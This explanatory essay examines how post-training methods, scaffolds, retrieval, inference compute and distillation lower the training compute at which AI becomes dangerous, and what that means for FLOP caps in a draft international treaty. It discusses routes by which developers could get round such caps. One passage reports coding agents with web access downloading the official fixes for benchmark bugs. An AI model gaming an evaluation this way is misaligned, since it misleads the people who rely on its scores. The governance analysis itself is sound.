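# How post-training improvements and inference compute lower the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous

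## Training compute as a measure of when AI becomes dangerous

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Researchers measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Developers have made AI systems more capable in large part by using more training compute, and some people who worry about dangerous AI have proposed limiting it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above a fixed number of FLOP. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

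*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would limit training FLOP rather than capability. A developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then the model may be impossible to contain. A regulator can calculate the FLOP in advance from the training plan, and inspectors can check the count by monitoring the chips. But choosing the limit requires some idea of how many FLOP it would take to train a dangerous system.

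### Counting FLOP

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and historically largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. If the model has N parameters and pretrains on D tokens, the compute is approximately

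C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) shows where the six comes from. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass then works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP per parameter.

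The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes the figures needed for an example. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters and pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it consists of many sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. Just 49 billion parameters are active for any one token, and those are the ones to count, a convention that *ÜberWeb* (2026) also follows in its table of open models:

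6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give an answer more than thirty times too high. For comparison, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, and Meta set a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars.

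The rule is approximate because it leaves out the compute used for looking back over earlier text, which grows with the length of the text. Another method estimates compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. An error of that size matters little in debates about caps, which are usually about factors of ten.

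### Why capability has followed compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded the loss of each, which is lower when the model predicts text better. When they split compute well between model size and data, the loss fell as a power law, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11 percent. The trend held over many orders of magnitude and showed no sign of changing at the upper end. Developers could therefore forecast a large model's loss from small experiments, which made spending ten times as much on the next model a reasonable bet.

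The evidence that loss predicts capability is weaker. Erben and colleagues conclude from the literature that compute predicts average performance over many tests to some extent, but does not reliably predict performance on any single task. The danger may well lie in a single task, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and no scaling law gives the loss at which a model can do that.

Scaling laws also assume that methods and data quality stay fixed, but both have changed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with about the same amount of compute. The later model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

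### Where compute goes in the life of a model

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) divides a model's life into pretraining, post-training and deployment. The formula above covers only pretraining.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. DeepSeek's account of V4 is a reasonably representative example. The company started from the pretrained model and trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work (tasks in which the model takes a series of actions). Each specialist first learned to imitate good examples (supervised fine-tuning). It then attempted tasks itself, and training reinforced whatever had led to success (reinforcement learning). Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists had learned.

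Fine-tuning takes the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Reinforcement learning takes more because the model also has to generate the text it trains on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10 FLOP per parameter for each generated token: 2 for the forward pass that generates it, 2 for a forward pass through a reference model for comparison, and 6 to train on it. The total includes the tokens from every attempt at every task.

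The share of compute that goes to post-training has grown quickly. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning the largest Llama 3 model took about 1 percent of its pretraining compute. For DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model (one trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before it answers), they estimate that post-training took about 20 percent of the total. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. Even that only doubles the FLOP count from pretraining, an increase of less than a third of an order of magnitude. Post-training may improve a model's capabilities much more than it raises the FLOP count. Erben and colleagues think the last fifth of R1's compute improved its reasoning far more than its share would suggest, though they caution that this is a single case.

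The third use of compute is running the trained model. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per active parameter. For V4-Pro that is about 10¹¹ FLOP, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about one ten-billionth of the compute used in pretraining. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but a cluster of only a few to run.

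Because a single answer takes so little compute, users can use much more on a hard question. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain by the 6ND rule, a quarter of what V4-Pro took. With a larger thinking budget, it achieves results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks, although it still trails on factual knowledge and the most complex agent tasks. A cap on training compute does not cover the compute used for that extra thinking.

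### Danger-onset compute

The danger-onset compute is the least training compute needed to build an AI system with a specified dangerous capability, using the methods available at a specified date. Training compute includes pretraining and post-training, but not the compute used to run the system after training.

The definition requires a stated capability because different dangers probably begin at different scales. Barnett counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm directly or can substantially help to develop another system that does. He also includes any system that someone could modify into either kind. Fine-tuning is a modification, so the definition covers models that could become dangerous through fine-tuning.

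Nobody knows the danger-onset compute for any of these capabilities, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge about their own proposal. The best way to express this uncertainty is as a probability distribution over FLOP, called the danger-onset distribution.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, is a well-known early attempt to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra made six estimates from biological reference points. The lowest had a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP and was based on the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. The highest had a median of about 10⁴¹ FLOP and was based on the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution. She gave these two little weight and put 65 percent on three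 estimates centred between 10³² and 10³⁷ FLOP. The resulting distribution is very wide, but its meaning is clear because Cotra tied it to the algorithms of 2020 and treated later progress as a separate input.

A smaller example shows how someone setting a cap would use such a distribution. **The numbers in it are invented.** Suppose that a panel of experts puts the median danger-onset compute for some capability at 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose also that their uncertainty forms a bell curve over the exponent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The chance that F FLOP or less is enough to build the dangerous system is then

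P(F) = Φ((log₁₀ F − 26) / 1.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, that is, the share of a standard bell curve lying to the left of a given point.

| Cap on training compute (FLOP) | Chance that a dangerous system is possible below the cap |
|---|---|
| 10²³ | 2% |
| 10²⁴ | 9% |
| 10²⁵ | 25% |
| 10²⁶ | 50% |
| 10²⁷ | 75% |
| 10²⁸ | 91% |

These points form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the exponent. A negotiator willing to accept a 5 percent chance would use the curve to set a cap of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. For a 1 percent chance, the cap drops to about 3 × 10²² FLOP.

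The risk under a given cap depends heavily on the spread of the distribution. With the same median and a standard deviation of 0.5, a cap as high as 10²⁵ would carry only a 2 percent chance of allowing dangerous AI. Greater uncertainty is therefore a reason for a lower cap, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the same reasoning to recommend a limit far below the training compute of the leading models.

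Experience can rule out the lower end of the curve. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP using the best methods of the day and the model lacks the dangerous capability, then the danger-onset compute for those methods must be more than that. But evaluators who fail to draw out the model's best performance will rule out too much of the curve.

### When the methods improve

The curve describes what people can build with a given set of methods, and developers keep improving the methods they apply after pretraining. Suppose a new post-training method or a better scaffold (software that gives a model tools and memory, or breaks up its task) improves every model as much as ten times the training compute would have. Researchers would call this a compute-equivalent gain of ten. The whole curve would shift one order of magnitude to the left, and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would carry the 25 percent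 chance that a cap of 10²⁵ carried before, even though nobody had raised or broken the cap.

Cotra did allow for progress by assuming that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, but that was probably too slow. Epoch AI relays the writer Scott Alexander's criticism that this assumption may have made her median date for transformative AI, around 2050, more than a decade too late.

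Better methods can reach a dangerous capability by two routes, and a cap on training bears on them very differently.

The first route is a new model that gets more out of each FLOP. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next release, which has 16 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the figure for V4-Pro. Before any post-training, the model roughly matches V4-Pro's pretrained version in knowledge, reasoning and coding, which DeepSeek attributes to a more efficient design and better data. DeepSeek then post-trained it on a much larger supply of automatically generated tasks, without using a new algorithm.

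The second route is to make an existing model more capable without a new pretraining run. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the coding model Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5, a finished model. Its developers trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of data, mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning on agent tasks. They called the first step "continued pretraining", so the line between pretraining and post-training is not always sharp, but they did not have to repeat the original run. Adding a scaffold to an existing model, or letting it think for longer, takes no training compute.

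The invented curve shows why the two routes need separate treatment. Suppose a harmless model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP already exists when a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes effect, which rules out the lower half of the curve. Methods then improve by a factor of ten. A new model trained at the cap performs like one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using the old methods, which is still in the range known to be harmless. The existing model now performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, and the chance that it has become dangerous is about one half. This assumes that the improvement helps both models equally, which may not be true, but the larger risk in the years just after a cap begins could come from existing models.

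Distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher), connects the two routes. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. The student's training compute is usually counted without the teacher's. Where large models already exist, a developer may be able to approach their abilities while staying well below the cap, although distillation alone does not make a student better than the best existing teacher.

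Scher and colleagues' draft treaty reflects this distinction. It would let people keep using models that predate the agreement, however large, and post-train them within a separate limit, one-tenth of the limit for new training runs. Neither limit counts the compute consumed when users run a model.

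## Converting later improvements into training compute

A cap on training compute is set in FLOP, but researchers usually report improvements made after pretraining as points on a test. Ten points on a maths exam may be a larger or smaller improvement than ten points on a reading exam, and neither figure shows how far a cap would have to fall to offset the improvement. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They apply it to post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model's performance after pretraining, whether or not they change its parameters.

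### From points to FLOP

The calculation has four steps.

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score that a model trained with C reaches with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Gain = C′ / C

The third step is the hardest because usually nobody has trained a plain model that scores exactly as well as the enhanced one. Researchers therefore have to estimate C′ from the plain models that exist.

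Sometimes the comparison gives only a lower bound on the gain. If a small enhanced model beats a larger plain one, C′ must be more than the larger model's training compute, provided that plain models improve with compute. For example, a small version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each of a set of school maths problems, and a verifier (a model trained to judge solutions) picked the best. This beat the largest GPT-3, which had no verifier and had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The gain was therefore more than 26, but how much more is unknown because there was no larger plain model to compare with.

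To get an actual estimate, Davidson and colleagues often assume that the score is log-linear in compute, so that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. Suppose that multiplying compute by k adds S points to a plain model's score, and that the enhancement adds s points. Then

Gain = k^(s/S)

They use this to compare two ways of training a verifier. In the older way, the verifier learns only from whether each solution's final answer is right. In the newer way, people check every step of the reasoning. With the older kind of verifier, a model scored 52 percent, and a larger model pretrained with about 200 times as much compute scored 72 percent. The newer kind added 8 points to the smaller model's score. So 200 times more compute was worth 20 points, the enhancement was worth 8, and the gain was

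200^(8/20) = 200^0.4 ≈ 8

The baseline already had a verifier, so this gain comes from improving an enhancement rather than adding one to a bare model. The gain was also calculated from a line through only two data points. If the larger model had scored 67 percent instead of 72, the same improvement of 8 percentage points would have given a gain of about 17.

The formula is even riskier to use when the enhancement adds more points than the gap between the plain models. On one question-answering test, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and Davidson and colleagues assume it took ten times as much compute to train. A new agent scaffold beat an older one by 39 points. From these figures, Davidson and colleagues estimate that the new scaffold is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400, but they call this estimate very uncertain.

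Test scores cannot follow a straight line indefinitely, since they start at the level of random guessing and stop at 100 percent. In 2025 Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to the pretraining compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models to estimate the gain from training models to reason. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the reasoning model o1, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, from which o1 was probably developed.

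Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, publish the equation of their curve, so it is possible to follow the calculation. They studied retrieval, which lets a model look up passages from its own training data while it answers a question. For models without retrieval, the fitted score on the MMLU exam is approximately

score = 0.25 + 0.69 / (1 + e^(−0.80 × (log₁₀ C − 22.4)))

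Random guessing scores 0.25, and the curve levels off at 0.94, the assumed highest achievable score. The smallest model, trained with 5.64 × 10²¹ FLOP, scored 0.487 alone and 0.606 with retrieval. The curve reaches 0.606 at 2.98 × 10²² FLOP, about 5.3 times the compute used to train the model, and this ratio is the gain from retrieval.

A sigmoid is almost flat near the top, so a small difference in score there becomes a large difference in compute. Epoch AI warns that a very large gain may refer to a "purely fictional" training run, because there is not enough text for it. The later GPT models also had better data and algorithms than the earlier ones, but the curve attributes all of their improvement to compute, so it probably understates the gain from reasoning.

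The gain also leaves out what an enhancement costs in extra training and inference, which Davidson and colleagues report separately.

### When more pretraining barely helps

The most extreme estimates in Davidson and colleagues' paper are for Minerva, a group of maths models introduced in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). Its developers fine-tuned Google's PaLM models on scientific text with the mathematical notation intact. They also used majority voting, in which the model solves each problem many times and submits its most common answer. The last column below shows the combined gain from both enhancements, estimated with the log-linear method.

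| Test | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B | Minerva 8B with voting | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% | 25.4% | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 1.5% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2,400 |
| MMLU-STEM | 22.0% | 39.1% | 58.7% | 43.4% | 12 |
| GSM8k | 4.1% | 33.0% | 56.5% | 28.4% | 6 |

The enhancements added about 24 points on both MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8k, a set of school problems, but the estimated compute gain is a factor of 1,200,000 on MATH and 6 on GSM8k. The estimates differ because the plain models improved with compute at very different rates. On GSM8k, a tenfold increase in compute added about 29 points, so the enhancements were equivalent to slightly less than one tenfold increase. On MATH, a tenfold increase added only about 4 points. At that rate, gaining 24 points takes six tenfold increases, or a factor of a million.

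PaLM 8B took about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to pretrain, by the 6ND rule. If the MATH estimate were right, a plain PaLM model would need about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to match Minerva 8B with voting. That is more than a thousand times what Meta budgeted for its largest Llama 3 model. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high and thought the log-linear model was probably the cause. All three plain models scored below 9 percent on MATH, so they may have been at the bottom of an S-shaped curve, just before it gets much steeper.

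The lower bound is more believable. Even without voting, Minerva 8B scored 14.1 percent on MATH and beat PaLM 540B, which took about 67 times as much compute to pretrain. So the gain was more than 67, but we can't tell from these scores how much more. A very high gain can mean that an enhancement is very good, or just that extra pretraining does little for that test.

The formula can mislead when extra pretraining appears to hurt performance. Davidson and colleagues also estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before answering. On a test called Aqua, the prompting raised the score of a model with 175 billion parameters by more than 10 points. But without the prompting, that model did worse than one with 52 billion parameters, and the formula produced a gain of 0.05. A gain of 0.05 would make the prompting equivalent to losing 95 percent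 of the training compute.

Aqua is not unusual. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares many model families and finds that pretrained models' scores often don't rise steadily with compute. The best scores after post-training rise much more consistently. If the pretrained models' scores go up and down, there may be several values of C′ or none.

### Unfair comparisons

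The definition assumes that developers trained every model compute-optimally, meaning with as little compute as its score required. But PaLM's developers trained all three sizes on 780 billion tokens, which is nearly 100 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about 1.4 for the largest. A common rule of thumb for compute-optimal training is 20, so the largest model was badly undertrained. A smaller model trained on more tokens would have reached the same score with less compute, so gains measured against the largest PaLM model are too high.

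To check how much this might matter, Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting with newer models that were probably better balanced. With PaLM models, the gain had been about 9 on two sets of maths problems. With the newer models, it was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests, the exception being Aqua. Some of the drop probably comes from the choice of tests, since most of the eight involve little mathematics.

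Another bias arises because the people who invent enhancements also choose the tests, and may pick ones that favour their method. Calculating a gain requires a comparison with larger models, which they are more likely to publish if their method does well. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, has an estimated gain of more than 3,900 when measured by how often people preferred its answers, which is what its training optimised for. It showed no gain on many standard language tests.

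When several pairs of models give a gain on the same test, Davidson and colleagues usually keep the highest, which may add to the bias. This makes sense for lower bounds, since the highest is the most informative, but it also favours whichever pair has the largest upward error.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy by combining results from 38 tests and 179 models into a single scale. Each model has a capability on this scale and each test has a difficulty, and the difference between the two predicts the model's score on that test. A gain measured on this scale would depend much less on any one test.

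If the danger lies in a narrow skill, though, a general average could be several times too high or too low for that skill. Fang and colleagues found that the gain from retrieval differed widely even between subjects within MMLU, averaging 2.5 for the humanities and 6.2 for science and mathematics.

### Tasks that a bare model cannot attempt

Davidson and colleagues describe an agent built on GPT-4 that searched the web, planned chemical experiments and sent instructions to a laboratory robot. A language model without a scaffold only takes in text and produces text, and more pretraining would not connect it to a robot. Its score on this task would be zero at any C, so C′ does not exist and the gain is undefined.

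The same thing happens whenever the older method stops improving before it reaches the required score. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) informally describes such a method as needing infinite compute.

For this reason, Davidson and colleagues don't estimate the gain from many of the scaffolds they review. They suggest comparing one scaffold with another, or using tasks that a model can at least attempt without a scaffold, such as short programming problems. Either method would produce an estimate, but comparing scaffolds would leave out whatever the original scaffold contributed, and using simpler tasks would leave out the ones people build agents to do.

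Readers could easily mistake an undefined gain for a missing or negligible one, when the scaffold may have made a dangerous task possible for the first time. Someone setting a cap can still ask how much training compute a model needs to succeed at the task with the scaffold, because that amount is defined even when no bare model could succeed.

### More capability or less compute

An enhancement can be expressed in terms of compute in two ways. Davidson and colleagues hold training compute fixed and express the gain in capability as the extra training compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced one. Gundlach and colleagues hold performance fixed and measure how much compute the new method saves in reaching it.

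Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains when the gain equals the saving. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, plain models form one line and enhanced models form another further left. If the lines are parallel, the horizontal distance between them is the same everywhere, so the gain equals the saving. It then makes sense to multiply a model's training compute by the gain and call the result its effective compute. If the lines are not parallel, the gain depends on scale and differs from the saving.

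Fang and colleagues' results show this happening. They measured retrieval at five scales.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute a plain model would need to match it with retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5.64 × 10²¹ | 2.98 × 10²² | 5.3 |
| 1.90 × 10²² | 1.36 × 10²³ | 7.2 |
| 7.04 × 10²² | 3.34 × 10²³ | 4.7 |
| 1.74 × 10²³ | 7.35 × 10²³ | 4.2 |
| 7.34 × 10²³ | 2.11 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 |

Consider the largest model, trained with about 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP. To match it with retrieval, a plain model would need 2.9 times as much compute. But suppose the aim is only to match the largest model *without* retrieval. The fourth row shows that a model with retrieval could do that with 1.74 × 10²³ FLOP, a saving of a factor of 4.2. (The fitted curve slightly overstates the largest plain model's score. Going by its measured score, the saving is about 6.)

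The saving is larger than the gain in this case because the smaller model uses retrieval, and retrieval helps smaller models more. When an enhancement helps larger models more, the saving is smaller than the gain.

Chain-of-thought prompting seems to be an enhancement of that kind. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) puts models from many families on one axis by estimating how many training FLOP a Llama 2 model would need to match each of them. It fits separate curves for GSM8k scores with and without chain-of-thought. The gain from chain-of-thought grows markedly as models become more capable, while the additional gain from majority voting changes much less.

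The clearest measurements come from changes to pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers, the design nearly all current language models use, and small LSTMs, an older design. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Their fitted curves imply that the saving nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

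Small experiments can also miss an improvement entirely. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that models using some techniques intended for large models performed worse than the baseline at the smallest sizes and only matched it at larger sizes.

Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning varies with training compute, according to Forethought's August 2026 article *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Forethought expects the gain to grow with compute, partly because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but it calls the evidence inconclusive.

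### Measuring near the danger level

Someone choosing a cap needs to know how far an enhancement lowers the danger-onset compute. That is the saving, measured near the danger level.

An invented example shows how much the choice of test model matters. Suppose that plain models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP and that an enhancement has a gain of about 3 at 10²⁴ FLOP, 10 at 10²⁵ and 32 at 10²⁶. An enhanced model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP performs like a plain one trained with 10²⁶, so the training compute at which models become dangerous falls by a factor of 10. An analyst who tested the enhancement on a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would expect a factor of only 3 and set the cap too high, while one who used a 10²⁶ FLOP model would expect a factor of 32 and set the cap lower than necessary.

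If gains grow with scale, low caps are safer than a single average gain suggests. On the invented curve from the previous section, a uniform tenfold gain raised the risk under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP from 9 to 25 percent. With the gains in this example, a new model trained at the cap performs like a plain one trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the risk rises only to 16 percent. Forethought uses similar reasoning to argue that a hard cap on training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied.

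The argument applies only to new models. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP before the cap took effect would get the full gain of 32, so gains that grow with scale make large existing models a bigger part of the problem.

Two lines of research come close to measuring what a cap needs. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) examines the point at which models begin to do better than chance on a task. On GSM8k and MMLU, fine-tuning moved that point towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. This measures the saving at the threshold of an ability, but in pretraining loss, which would have to be converted into FLOP. *Prescriptive Scaling* estimates, for each amount of pretraining compute, a high score that models can attain after post-training. Reading that curve at a fixed score gives the compute required, without the need for a plain model, but the curve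 reflects only the post-training methods that developers have already used.

Neither approach can safely reach the danger level, because that would mean building the dangerous system. Analysts have to extrapolate from weaker models, and the results are very sensitive to how the gain changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of up to 29 million parameters, extrapolated to the much larger training runs of 2023, and estimated a total reduction in compute by a factor of 3,360 relative to the LSTM. They then varied the difference between the two designs' slopes by 25 percent up and down, holding the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The estimated factor ranged from 485 to 35,860, a spread of almost two orders of magnitude.

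## Prompting, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning

The least expensive ways to improve a trained model change only the text it receives or the software around it. Others change its parameters, but use a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining. The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues covers both. Its examples are dated, but they are simple enough to show where the gains come from.

### How the cheaper enhancements work

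Few-shot prompting adds a few solved examples to the model's input to show what the task is. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with solved examples scored higher than the 175-billion-parameter version without them. Both versions had trained on the same number of tokens, so few-shot prompting improved the score by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did. On two other tests, it matched only about a twofold increase. Few-shot prompting takes no training, but the model has to process the examples every time. In three cases that Davidson and colleagues checked, this multiplied the inference compute by 5 to 50.

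Chain-of-thought prompting works because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer at once, it can do little computation on a problem that takes several steps. Writing out the steps lets it do more computation and use the result of each step in the next. The reasoning was up to ten times as long as the answer alone, so inference took up to ten times as much compute. Developers now train models to reason this way without a special prompt.

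Tools let a model pass part of its work to other software. Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. A calculator does arithmetic exactly, and a search engine supplies facts that a small model has not memorised. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with 1.5 × 10²² for pretraining. Toolformer beat the largest GPT-3 on some tests of facts, maths and dates, but it was not much better at translation, even with a translator.

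WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that learned to use a web browser from about 6,200 human demonstrations. Multiplying the number of demonstrations by eight improved its answers more than increasing the model's size from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters.

Web access can also inflate a score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested coding agents on published software bugs. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71 percent of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

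The LATS scaffold has the model propose several actions, such as drafts of a program, test them, reflect on what went wrong and continue from the most promising one. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with few-shot prompting on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. LATS needed no training, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it took 80 times as much inference compute, because it tried five options at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each option.

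OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 with ordinary fine-tuning. It trained the model on about 13,000 examples of people following instructions, then used reinforcement learning to favour the kind of answers that people preferred. The two steps together took about 0.3 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Inference compute, as a multiple of the original |
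|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on some tests of facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT | More than 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 |
| LATS agent | More than 10 on programming | None | About 80 |
| InstructGPT | More than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | 1 |

The inference figure for WebGPT is probably too low, because the model also has to read the web pages it finds.

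Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1 percent of pretraining compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. The gains have all the measurement problems described in the previous section, but the compute needed to achieve them is much easier to calculate.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would limit post-training compute to one-tenth of the cap on training compute. Fine-tuning that takes 1 percent of pretraining compute would fit within that limit for any model trained with up to ten times the cap, and fine-tuning that takes 0.01 percent would fit for models trained with up to a thousand times the cap.

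### Why a little fine-tuning can do so much

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. A pretrained model was trained on a huge amount of expert work but also a lot of bad work, and it continues whatever text it receives. Post-training makes the useful behaviour more likely. The article's example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose developers raised its average score on their post-training tests from 35 to 48 between two versions while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

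The main objection is that post-training also teaches new skills. Developers have improved models' maths by fine-tuning them on as many as 14 million examples, which seems like far more than a model would need if it already had the ability. Interconnects replies that most of the improvement came early in the fine-tuning. It accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but argues that drawing out existing ones is much more efficient. It also notes that the two are hard to tell apart, because it is hard to check whether a skill appeared in a model's pretraining data.

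If Interconnects is right that pretraining largely limits what fine-tuning can achieve with little compute, a cap on pretraining would still provide much of its protection. Large existing models would also have the most unused ability for fine-tuning to draw out. If post-training can instead teach new skills with little compute, a cap on pretraining gives less protection.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

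In distillation, the training examples come from another model. Orca (2023) is a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Davidson and colleagues, pretraining took about 8 × 10²² FLOP, and fine-tuning added about 2.5 percent. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues guess that ChatGPT took about ten times as much compute to train, with a plausible range of 4 to 24 times.

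The roughly tenfold gain leaves out the compute used to train the teachers. A common estimate for GPT-4, one of those teachers, is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 240 times Orca's total. DistilBERT's figure of 3 percent also leaves out its teacher's training compute.

Generating the fine-tuning examples adds very little compute. Orca's training set had about 6 million examples of perhaps 1,000 tokens each. A teacher model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro could generate those 6 billion tokens with about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap.

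An estimate of the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time should include the compute used to train the teacher model, but an estimate of what a developer needs today should leave it out, because the teacher already exists and any number of students can learn from it. An estimate of danger-onset compute should therefore state which teachers are available, as well as the date of the methods it assumes.

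Developers now also use distillation within a single project. In 2026, DeepSeek distilled V4's specialists into one model. The teachers and the student came from the same pretraining run, so leaving the teachers out of the compute count omits only the specialists' post-training. When a developer distils from another company's model, the count can omit an entire pretraining run.

Suppose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes effect when a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is already available. If distillation gives the same gain as it did for Orca, a student trained at the cap would perform like an ordinary model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. With DistilBERT's ratio, it would perform almost as well as a teacher trained with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both cases are old and involve small models, so these figures are only illustrative. But they suggest a cap could do little to stop developers from recreating abilities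 somewhat below those of the best available teacher.

The risk then depends on what the teacher can do. If every available teacher is harmless, copying their abilities into a smaller model does not make that model dangerous. But if a company lets people collect large numbers of answers from a dangerous model, they may be able to use those answers to train a dangerous student below the cap, even if the company keeps the original model's parameters secure.

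A student can still exceed its teacher's usual performance when a computer can check the answers, because it can then learn only from the correct ones. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small model learned from a larger model's solutions to programming puzzles. The small model solved 7.5 percent of the test problems before this training, 21.5 percent after training on unchecked solutions, and 38.2 percent after training only on solutions that passed a check. In a related experiment, models wrote their own puzzles and learned from their own correct solutions. The smallest model improved more than it would have with 22 times the training compute, although the baseline had no fine-tuning for coding. Developers could keep making progress this way after a cap stops them from training larger teachers, at least in fields where checking answers is easy.

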